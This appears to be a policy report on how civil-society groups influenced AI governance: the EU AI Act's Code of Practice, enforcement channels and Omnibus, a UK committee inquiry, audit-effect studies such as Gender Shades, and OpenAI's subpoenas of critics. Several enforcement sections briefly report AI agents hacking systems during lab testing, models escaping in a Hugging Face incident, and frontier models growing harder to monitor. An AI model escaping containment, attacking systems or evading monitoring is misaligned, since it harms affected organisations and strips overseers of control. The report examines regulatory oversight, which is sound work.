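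The final wording gives little evidence of whether comments influenced it. Its five types of risk follow Article 3(65) in the same order, so the drafters could have taken them from the Act rather than from comments. The references to child abuse material and intimate images were already in the March draft.

The change to how long companies must keep records of serious incidents is smaller and easier to trace. The second draft required 12 months. In March, the drafters wrote that stakeholders found this too short, and raised it to 36 months. The final text requires five years. But the drafters rarely named the people who had persuaded them, so a group that had asked for longer retention could show that the rule had changed as it wanted, but not necessarily that its own submission had mattered.

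One company also agreed with the rights groups about the list of four compulsory risks, so opinion did not divide simply between industry and campaigners. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a response to the third draft, criticised the list and called for later updates to let companies concentrate on more immediate concerns. This agreement is more informative because Hugging Face's commercial interests differ from the rights groups' interests.

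### Who had the drafters' attention

By one count, civil society supplied 11% of the participants and industry nearly half. These shares alone are weak evidence of influence, because the working groups did not vote on the text and the chairs could have adopted a good argument from a single participant. But companies with more participants can answer more questions, attend more meetings and repeat a point often enough to make it seem widely shared.

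Access to the chairs may have mattered more. The European Commission's third draft lists workshops for model providers among the main features of the process. Civil-society participants also had at least one workshop of their own, on 24 March 2025. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that one participant there spoke of the need to ask less of AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. They took the downgrading of rights as a sign that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests".

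One good reason to talk to providers separately is that they have to carry out the measures and know which ones would fail for technical reasons. A voluntary code is also of little use if the most important companies refuse to sign, which gives them bargaining power that no campaign group has, even with equal access to meetings. The joint letter warned that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

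The text suggests that companies got much of what they wanted, but not everything. Between the second and third drafts, the chairs removed detailed performance indicators, dropped a requirement to re-evaluate models every six months, and allowed companies to give researchers access through an ordinary programming interface. They attributed several of these changes to feedback. However, external evaluation remained despite objections that it was too burdensome, and the final text reintroduced a six-monthly deadline, this time for updating reports on a company's most capable models.

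Some members of the European Parliament claimed that drafters made last-minute deletions before publishing the final Code. A comparison of the published versions neither confirms nor refutes this. One example is the duty to publish safety documents, which was important to CAIDP and CDT because outsiders can check only what they can read. The second draft required signatories to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions. The March draft required them to publish information only where this was necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risks. The final Code, published in July, required summarised versions "as necessary". The largest weakening of this duty therefore appeared publicly in March. But drafters could have restored stronger wording in the spring and removed it before July, and the published versions would not show it.

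### Technical standards

The Code is partly a stopgap until harmonised standards are ready. EU product-safety laws, including the AI Act, usually set general requirements and leave the technical detail to these standards. The Commission asks one of three European bodies, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, to write a standard. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must treat it as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Following the Code does not give a company this presumption.

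Civil society has limited formal power over these standards, despite their legal effect. EU law requires the standards bodies to let organisations representing consumers, workers and environmental interests take part, and the EU helps to fund some of these organisations. They can attend technical committees and comment on drafts, but national standards bodies cast the deciding votes at CEN and CENELEC. A campaign group can try to influence its national body's position, but that takes years of meetings about technical detail, and most groups lack the resources to take part for that long.

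CEN and CENELEC have also been slow. The Commission originally asked them for AI standards by April 2025, but the work continued into 2026. That request covered high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models, so completing the standards would not in itself replace the Code.

Campaigners nevertheless treated the Code as a precedent for later standards. The joint letter called the March draft unfit as a model for them because it mentioned fundamental rights only for information and did not tell companies where to start investigating. CDT cited Article 41, which lets the Commission write its own specifications if a standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. It found it "perplexing" that the Code should be allowed a failing serious enough to justify overriding a standard. The comparison is fair, although Article 41 permits the Commission to act but does not require it to.

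The drafts also show how standards can enter a legal text without much attention. In March, the drafters proposed that a company could satisfy the Code's measures on resources and risk culture by following certain international standards or a risk-management guide from NIST, the US standards agency. Commenters had asked for this kind of shortcut. The drafters also defined "state of the art" partly by industry consensus. If both provisions had survived, the industry and bodies outside the EU would have decided some of what the Code required.

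Neither survived in that form. The final text says only that companies may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the same topics. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, "beyond best practice", so a company can no longer defend a weak method just by showing that its competitors use it. This change attracted far less attention than the list of risks, but it could matter more in a dispute over whether a company's testing was good enough.

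### Evidence to a British committee

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, so groups that wanted binding rules there first had to argue for a law. In July 2025 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry into whether existing law protected people from AI. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions with witnesses from universities, campaign groups, regulators and technology companies. According to a transcript published by Parliament, one witness called the government's public position "uncritical and deregulatory". Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reported from a later session that at least 13 British regulators had some responsibility for AI, but none was dedicated to it.

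The Joint Committee on Human Rights agreed with much of this criticism. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, it called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions. It also objected that AI developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to prevent harm. CDT had made nearly the same complaint about the EU Code of Practice.

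The witnesses supplied evidence for the committee's conclusions, as the committee itself says, but it is harder to credit any one of them. In *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the campaign group Privacy International, which gave written and oral evidence, lists its invitation to testify as the result it achieved and does not claim credit for any of the recommendations.

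Comments on the EU Code went to drafters with a legal mandate to produce a text. The British committee can only make recommendations, and the government had two months to respond. Privacy International reports that the government made no commitments by the deadline, and that it has joined other organisations in a protest letter to the prime minister. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement to keep AI under human control, and indicated that shared principles should come before a British bill.

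## Complaints, alerts and advice under the EU AI Act

Outside groups that want the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models enforced have to persuade the Commission's AI Office to act. Developers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Office has opened channels for reporting breaches, but none lets a watchdog file a formal complaint that a developer has failed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

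### From questions to fines

The AI Office's mildest power is to demand documents and information, which companies must provide. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores one request can receive another, and then a fine if it still does not answer. Refusal is punishable on its own, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, so the Office does not first have to prove that the company broke a safety rule.

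The Office can also evaluate a model itself, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. The Commission may ask for source code, the model's weights and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It may also make the company turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The company cannot set the terms of access, whereas OpenAI did so for METR and Redwood Research. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This could leave few candidates, since the most experienced testers often work for the companies.

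If the Office finds a problem, it can require the company to comply with the Act or to reduce a serious risk, or it can accept the company's commitments and make them binding. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn from the market or recalled. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if the evidence appears at first sight to show an infringement.

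The last step is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, although a company with many European customers might lose more from a withdrawal. Before imposing a fine, the Commission shows the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond. It normally has five years from the infringement to impose the fine, but each request for information restarts that period, up to a general limit of ten years.

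Few people do this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 staff. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two figures may describe much the same team. The Office sent requests to more than 30 companies in August, so either figure is about one person per company.

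When it announced the start of enforcement, the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four risks that must be assessed under the Code of Practice, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's list is closer than the Code to what rights groups had asked for. It doesn't bind companies, but it may indicate how the AI Office will read their risk assessments.

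### Five ways to reach the AI Office

Outside findings can enter through two complaint channels, a whistleblower tool and two advisory bodies.

| Route | Who may use it | What it covers | What the Office must do | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool (Article 85) | Anyone, under their own name | AI systems that the Office alone supervises, but not the rules for models | Take the complaint into account | None reported |
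| Downstream complaint (Article 89) | Providers of AI systems built on another company's model, under their own name | All the rules for general-purpose models | Examine it, and hear the complainant before closing any proceedings that it started | None reported |
| Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional connection to a provider, anonymously if they wish | Models and systems that the Office supervises | Follow up confidentially | None reported |
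| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The Scientific Panel | Models that pose a concrete risk at EU level or qualify as having systemic risk | It may use its powers but does not have to | None reported |
| Advisory Forum | Members chosen by the Commission | Advice on the Act in general | Nothing specific | Two meetings, with topics for advice still under discussion |

A route marked "None reported" may still have been used. The Office handles complaints and whistleblower reports confidentially, so outsiders may never learn that one of them started a case.

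### What Article 85 leaves out

Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain of "an infringement of the provisions of this Regulation", as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024). The complaint must go to a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that checks products already on sale, but the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models under a separate part of the Act.

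The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* therefore excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model providers, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. The exclusion is a reasonable reading of the Act, although a complainant could point out that Article 85 makes no exception for particular provisions.

According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the tool covers AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, with some exceptions, and AI systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT and Grok appear to belong to both groups.

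If a watchdog had evidence that Grok still makes sexual images of real people without their consent, it could use the tool to complain, because the ban that took effect on 2 December applies to AI systems. It could not use the tool to complain that xAI never properly assessed the systemic risks of the model behind Grok, because that complaint falls under Article 55. The tool probably would not have covered AI Forensics' January request for a check of xAI's commitments under the Code either.

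A watchdog can still write to the AI Office. *Article 89 Monitoring Actions* states that the Office may take the action needed to monitor model providers, including their adherence to the Code of Practice. It can therefore follow up a letter or a newspaper article, but the sender of a letter has no formal role in any follow-up.

Even a complaint within the tool's scope gives the complainant few rights. The complainant gets a reference number, and the Office tells them if the matter is outside its remit. With their consent, it may pass the complaint to a national authority. It does not promise to investigate or to explain a decision not to. The tool resembles what McCubbins and Schwartz called fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to report problems, but the EU does not require anyone to act on the reports.

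### Complaints from a developer's customers

A downstream provider builds an AI system on someone else's model, for example a legal research tool that runs on one of Anthropic's models. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), such a company may complain about suspected breaches of any of Articles 53 to 55, including the rules on systemic risk. If its complaint leads the Commission to open proceedings, the Commission must hear its views before closing them, a right that other complainants lack.

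These companies also have strong commercial reasons to stay quiet. PPC Land observes that a complainant must accuse a supplier it depends on, under its own name, in a file the supplier can later read. A customer might take that risk to get missing technical documents it needs for its own product, but it has much less reason to do so over a loss of control in the supplier's laboratory.

A watchdog might qualify as a downstream provider by offering the public a chatbot built on the model it wants to complain about. The Commission asks complainants to explain on the form why they qualify, and it could be sceptical of a product created just to get standing. Being a victim is not enough to qualify, so Hugging Face could use this channel against OpenAI only if it provided an AI system built on an OpenAI model.

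### Insiders and appointed experts

The European Commission's AI Act Whistleblower Tool is the best channel for reporting breaches that leave no public trace. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous and answer the AI Office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the tool opened in November 2025 to employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, among others. A firm that a developer pays to test its models could presumably report as a contractor, even if its contract bars it from publishing its findings. An independent watchdog has no such tie to the developer, so it would have to persuade someone inside the company to report.

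The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts selected by the Commission. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act specifically lists such an alert as a reason to evaluate a model. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company for the panel's work.

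An alert should carry more weight than a campaign group's letter because the Commission chose the panel's experts for their knowledge and their independence from AI providers. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model without an open call, so an expert who raised a concern about a model could later evaluate it. Watchdogs cannot issue an alert, but they can send evidence to panel members and hope the panel takes it up.

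The panel is still new, and its members first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The lack of a public alert about the summer's hacking incidents is not necessarily a failure, since the Commission already knew about them and was questioning the companies.

### The Advisory Forum's late start

The Advisory Forum brings together industry, start-ups, civil society and academics to advise the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states. Applications closed in September 2025. Seven months later the Commission had announced neither the members nor a first meeting.

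On 29 April 2026, 30 organisations and five researchers wrote to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office. Their letter, published by ECNL (2026), called the Forum the only formal mechanism in the Act for gathering advice from different kinds of stakeholders. Without it, the signatories argued, stakeholders often needed contacts in Brussels and knowledge of how its institutions work to contribute effectively. Groups with uncertain funding also needed dates so they could plan for staff to take part.

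By then the Forum had missed several important decisions. In *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL complained that the Commission had discussed the AI Omnibus in "Reality Checks" with a small group, mostly from industry. According to CMS (2026), the Commission also consulted between 12 March and 9 April on its procedural rules for investigating model providers. Civil-society groups could respond to that consultation like anyone else, but the Forum could not advise on it.

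The Forum's members took office in June. Brejlová's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* reports that they include Lukáš Benzl, head of the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence. The letter may have hurried the Commission, but the selection had begun the previous autumn and the Act already required a Forum. The members started too late to influence the Omnibus, because Parliament and the member states had agreed on its content on 7 May.

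*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum elected two co-chairs for two-year terms at its second meeting, on 16 November. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe represents non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company, represents commercial members. Lazaro Cabrera had been one of the main critics of how the Code of Practice treated fundamental rights, and CDT Europe had signed the April letter.

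The AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work and recent AI incidents, and members discussed whether to advise on AI companions or AI agents. Membership is the closest the AI Act comes to the seat that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for public-interest groups, but it brings none of the powers they proposed.

### The first requests for information

Before August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI had volunteered access, while Anthropic was still under pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. A Commission spokesperson said that once the Commission's powers took effect, it would make sure it got that access "if needed".

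The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

Most of these requests were about copyright. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations.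 She did not name the recipients, but said some providers received no request because they had already been in close dialogue with the Commission.

In November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk's summary of reporting by Maximilian Henning, it asked how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what each company had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December the Commission had not publicly announced a fine or a withdrawal under the rules for models.

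### Who alerted the Commission

The best evidence suggests that the Commission learned of the hacking incidents from the companies themselves. According to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents privately before they became public. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

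Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, gave a less flattering account. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes his complaint that the EU learned of the Hugging Face hack from "a company blog post". The officials were better placed to know when the companies had contacted them, but they also had reason to appear well informed. Both accounts could be true if the companies told the Commission privately and members of Parliament learned of the hack from the blog post.

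The November questions were therefore about incidents that companies had already disclosed and the press had covered heavily. No watchdog is known to have reported the incidents to the Commission first, and the public accounts of the questions do not mention one. A possible exception is the question about models becoming harder to monitor, which refers to reports that might have come from outside researchers. Those reports might equally have come from the companies, which publish research on the same problem.

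The August requests have a more routine explanation. The Office's powers had begun three weeks earlier, and anyone could see which developers had not published a training-data summary. Euractiv had previously reported that many summaries were missing or lacked detail, and this coverage may have helped prompt the requests, but the Commission was already asking companies informally. This is closer to a regulator's own routine monitoring ("police patrol" oversight) than to a response to outside complaints ("fire alarm" oversight).

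The questions about outside evaluators most closely match what civil-society groups asked for in their comments on the Code. But the final Code already required outside testing, so officials could have taken the questions from it. If those groups influenced the August requests, they probably did so a year earlier, by helping to keep the requirement in the Code.

### Models still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the hacks occurred, and it is uncertain whether the Act's rules for models apply at that stage. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the problem in October, and 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains it in detail. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A "provider" is someone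 who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Together, these definitions suggest that a developer has no duties for a model it keeps in the laboratory.

Article 52 provides one reasonable argument against such a broad exemption. It requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen while the model is still in training. This requirement would be strange if the Act had nothing to do with unreleased models. But providers only have to tell the Commission that the model exists, which doesn't show that all their other duties start at the same time.

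The facts of the Hugging Face hack might also weaken OpenAI's position. Stan reported that the escaped models included Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, the exemption for models not yet on the market would not obviously cover it. OpenAI could reply that an experimental version with its safeguards removed is a different model from the one customers use.

The Commission can avoid some of this dispute by asking about models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released. Both companies must protect those models from theft and control the models' systemic risks, and a failure in the lab may be evidence that their general precautions are poor. A fine for the hack itself would be harder to defend in court.

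American states have only partly closed the same gap. 虎嗅网 notes that California's threshold includes computing power used to retrain a model and that Illinois's law expressly covers development, but that both states still tie their main disclosure duties to deployment. If a watchdog discovers a dangerous practice inside a laboratory, the law may therefore barely cover it until the product launches.

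### How quickly to use the powers

Some groups want the Commission to be much tougher. In November, the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the EU's national leaders in the European Council. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they asked leaders to ensure that the Commission follows up its information requests with its other powers where necessary, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

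The letter's most useful proposal is for the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report about their own models, including evaluation results. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on this self-reported information. For example, a developer reports how much computing power it used to train a model, and that figure helps determine whether the rules on systemic risk apply. An information request cannot verify such figures by itself, because it produces another statement from the same company. The signatories also want the EU to support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board.

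The Future of Life Institute has concentrated on procedure. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, published on 19 November, responds to draft rules for cases about AI systems, which are separate from the rules already in force for models. The institute broadly supports the draft but asks for more protection for third parties that give the Commission information, and for equal treatment of the parties on time limits.

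Under the rules for AI models, anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for a case agrees that the accused company may get access to them. Normally, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can read the full versions under a confidentiality agreement, while the company itself sees redacted copies of the documents the Commission relies on. The Commission can withhold a document only in exceptional circumstances. The company needs to see the evidence against it to defend itself, but a watchdog with a source inside a laboratory might hesitate to hand over anything that could identify the source.

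In July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause on parts of the Act, including rules for general-purpose models, and warned that "unclear, overlapping" regulation threatened Europe's competitiveness. The Commission at first resisted, as the title of Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* indicates. Smaller firms made a narrower request in the European Digital SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*, which asked for a delay to the high-risk rules because the technical standards were late.

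The smaller firms had a good point, because a company with no legal department can hardly prepare for a rule before the instructions for following it are finished. The argument is weaker for the largest model developers, which had a Code from July 2025 and a further year before anyone could fine them.

The Commission has delayed the high-risk rules but not the enforcement of the rules for models. It has preferred to talk to model providers before making formal demands. Mätzler calls its supervision before August "very cooperative", and Virkkunen's account of whom the Office contacted suggests that it still preferred dialogue where that was working. This resembles the first stage of what Ayres and Braithwaite call responsive regulation. The approach suits a small office because willing companies can explain a new technology faster than officials could investigate it.

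Their warning about capture also applies here. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company in "close dialogue" with the Commission has given full answers or merely avoided a formal request. If the Commission published the names of the companies it questions and the subjects it asks about, watchdogs could compare those subjects with the companies' public statements. Instead, it has disclosed the requests mainly through interviews and spokespeople.

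### The Omnibus and the public register

The Omnibus has also reduced what outsiders can learn about high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing. Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a provider may decide that its system used in one of these areas is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then enter the system in a public EU database.

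The Commission proposed abolishing that requirement. Civil-society groups campaigned against the change, and the final agreement kept registration but shortened the entries. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by nine organisations, explains that providers no longer have to state publicly why they consider themselves exempt or in which member states the system is on the market. The groups say they "pushed hard" to save the register, but their influence is difficult to separate from that of their campaign partners and the legislators who negotiated the text.

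For example, a provider might claim that its tool for ranking job applicants is exempt because it only sorts application forms. Under the original rules, a watchdog could have read that reason, then tested the tool and shown that it also scored candidates. The Midas Project used the same method in California. The shorter entry shows only that the provider claims an exemption, so the watchdog has to guess the reason before it can challenge it.

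Removing the list of countries causes a more practical problem. National authorities supervise most of these systems, so a Polish group that finds a suspicious entry needs to know whether the system is available in Poland. It could ask the provider, but the provider may not answer. Authorities can still demand the provider's internal documents, but they are less likely to do so if nobody outside has noticed a possible problem.

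The Omnibus also postpones the main duties for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into certain regulated products to 2 August 2028. EDRi warns that this encourages companies to launch early, because a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 may escape the full requirements unless its provider substantially modifies it. A watchdog could find a fault in such a system that the Act was meant to prevent, but have no high-risk duty to cite.

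The campaigners urged the European Parliament to reject the package, but Parliament adopted it on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026). The register covers AI systems, not general-purpose models, so the shorter entries do not affect what outsiders can learn about frontier developers.

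## Before-and-after studies, and pressure on the assessors

A single case can show that an outside assessment came before a legal step, and sometimes that it helped cause that step, but not how often assessments have any effect. To measure that, researchers need to compare companies that outsiders assessed with similar companies that nobody assessed, preferably both before and after the assessment. An early comparison of this kind in AI, from 2018, concerns facial analysis software.

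### The companies that Gender Shades named

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that classify the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. Their audit, Gender Shades, used pictures of roughly equal numbers of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned members of parliaments. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The companies received the findings in December 2017 and were named publicly two months later.

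In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same three products and added one each from Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the last two columns is the difference, in percentage points, between a product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Company | Named in the audit | Errors, 2017 | Errors, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
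| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

IBM released a new version in 66 days, while Microsoft and Face++ took about 190. IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that the audit influenced them.

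The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker because nobody had tested their products in 2017. The effect of an audit is the difference between two changes:

effect = improvement at named companies − improvement at unnamed companies

The named companies' overall error rates fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points. The audit could account for all of that drop if Amazon and Kairos did not improve at all in those 15 months, but would account for none of it if they improved by just as much. A zero effect is possible but less likely, because Amazon and Kairos would both have had to start with higher error rates than IBM, the worst of the three named companies.

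Amazon and Kairos were also an imperfect control group. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with Gender Shades. If Kairos had already improved its product in response, the comparison would understate the audit's effect. With only five companies, one unusual company could change the result.

The improvements were real but narrow. The US standards agency NIST later tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the Gender Shades test, but it counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. The researchers measured 16.97%.

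None of these companies had a legal duty to fix its product. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited the audit in letters to three federal agencies, and several American cities later restricted face recognition. But civil-liberties groups had campaigned for those restrictions. The evidence that Gender Shades changed products is therefore much better than the evidence that it changed the law.

### How polluters respond to ratings

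Researchers have studied environmental ratings for longer than AI assessments. American companies must report their toxic emissions, so researchers can check a rating's effect against a figure that the rating agency did not produce. No comparable figure exists for how safely a company develops AI.

Much of this research uses ratings from KLD Research & Analytics, an agency that served socially minded investors. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) predicted that companies with poor ratings would respond most, especially if they could improve cheaply or expected to gain more from improving. An earlier version of the study, *Shamed and Able* (2007), used an expansion in the scope of the agency's ratings as a natural experiment, comparing the environmental performance of more than 650 American companies. The results supported the prediction about companies that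 could improve cheaply. According to Boston College's summary, companies in highly regulated industries were also more likely to improve.

In 2015 Sharkey and Bromley asked whether ratings also affect unrated companies. According to Chicago Booth, they tracked pounds of toxic emissions from companies that joined the ratings list between 2001 and 2004 and from companies that did not. Companies responded to being on the list whether their rating was good or bad. Unrated companies also cut their emissions as the agency rated more of their peers, but only in highly regulated industries. Managers in those industries may have expected their own companies to be rated soon.

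These results suggest that ratings and regulation reinforce each other. If AI companies behave similarly, a scorecard should have more effect now that California and the EU can impose fines than it would have had in 2022. It might also influence companies it does not cover.

A good rating can have the opposite effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, in which companies that received favourable ratings later performed worse. A company at the top of an AI scorecard might feel less pressure to improve, so an assessor may do more good by listing the leader's failings than by praising it.

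Chatterji, Levine and Toffel examined whether KLD's ratings were accurate. KLD's "concerns" summarised past performance fairly well, and companies with more of them had slightly more pollution and legal violations in later years. Its "strengths" did not accurately predict either. A regulator reading an AI scorecard might therefore have more reason to follow up the criticisms than to rely on the praise, although a result about factories may not apply to AI laboratories.

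Before-and-after changes at AI companies are harder to interpret. Companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index improved on their provisional scores mostly by clarifying or updating their disclosures. X restricted Grok during an international scandal, so no one can say how much researchers' counts contributed.

### Selection, luck and publicity

Watchdogs tend to assess companies that are already under pressure. A group may choose a company because journalists have criticised it or because a regulator seems interested, and the same pressure may make the company change its behaviour. The assessment would then come before the change without causing it. Assigning companies to assessment at random would solve this, but there are too few frontier developers for a large experiment, and most watchdogs would not agree to ignore a company they thought dangerous.

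A company's score can also improve through luck alone. Suppose half the variation in companies' scores reflects lasting differences between them and half reflects luck, such as an unusually bad year. A company that scores 20 points below the mean would then score, on average, only about 10 points below it next time, even if it changed nothing, and a company 20 points above the mean would lose about 10. This effect, called regression to the mean, could produce both patterns in the environmental research, improvement after poor ratings and decline after good ones, so researchers need similar unrated companies for comparison.

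A simple comparison between rated and unrated companies can understate the ratings' effect, because unrated companies may respond to the ratings too. In Sharkey and Bromley's study, some unrated companies cut their emissions because their peers had ratings.

Companies may also improve only what an assessor measures. The Gender Shades paper contained enough information for others to recreate its test, as IBM did. Raji and Buolamwini therefore acknowledge that companies may have tuned their products to that test, and that the products might do less well on other sets of faces. An AI developer that wants a better grade can publish a policy much faster than it can change how its engineers work.

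Finally, groups publicise their successes more than their failures. A watchdog might make 20 allegations, each about a company that had a 10% chance of facing legal action anyway. Even if regulators ignored the watchdog, there would be an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that legal action would follow at least one allegation. The watchdog could then truthfully announce that the authorities acted after its warning, so anyone judging its influence would need to know about the other allegations too.

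### Who pays the assessors and who lets them in

Companies can fairly ask who funds their critics. A donor with a stake in one company could pay a group to investigate only its rival. Each allegation might be accurate, but the public would get a distorted picture of which company behaved worst.

Funding matters less when outsiders can check the evidence. The Midas Project quoted OpenAI's framework in its February 2026 allegation, so readers could test the argument without knowing who had paid for it. Readers have to trust the assessor much more when the reasons for a grade are partly confidential, as in the AI Safety Index.

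The groups are also less independent of one another than they appear. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reports that Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which worked on SB 53. Revanur has also graded companies for the AI Safety Index, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, publicly supported the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's rules. These ties are not improper, but a regulator that hears the same concern from three such groups should not count it as three independent findings.

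Some potential funders have conflicts of interest. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's business and that the two have largely the same directors. A watchdog that took a grant from the foundation would be taking money from a part-owner of a company it might need to criticise.

Assessors also need access to what they assess. Buolamwini and Gebru used the companies' products as any paying developer could, so they did not need permission. But this kind of testing can breach a company's terms of service and, in the United States, carries a risk under computer-crime law. Investigators who need to see inside a company have to accept its conditions, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. Such investigators may also hesitate to criticise a company if they hope to be let in again.

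### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several of its critics. It suggested that they were connected to Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and now a competitor, who had sued to stop its conversion into a for-profit company. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas, including the Midas Project, Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute.

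OpenAI's requests went well beyond evidence of funding from Musk. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reports that the company wanted the Midas Project to name every funder, with dates and amounts, and to hand over all its documents about OpenAI's governance and structure, which included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also demanded Encode's communications about SB 53, which the legislature was still debating. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly had to look for documents about two other California bills.

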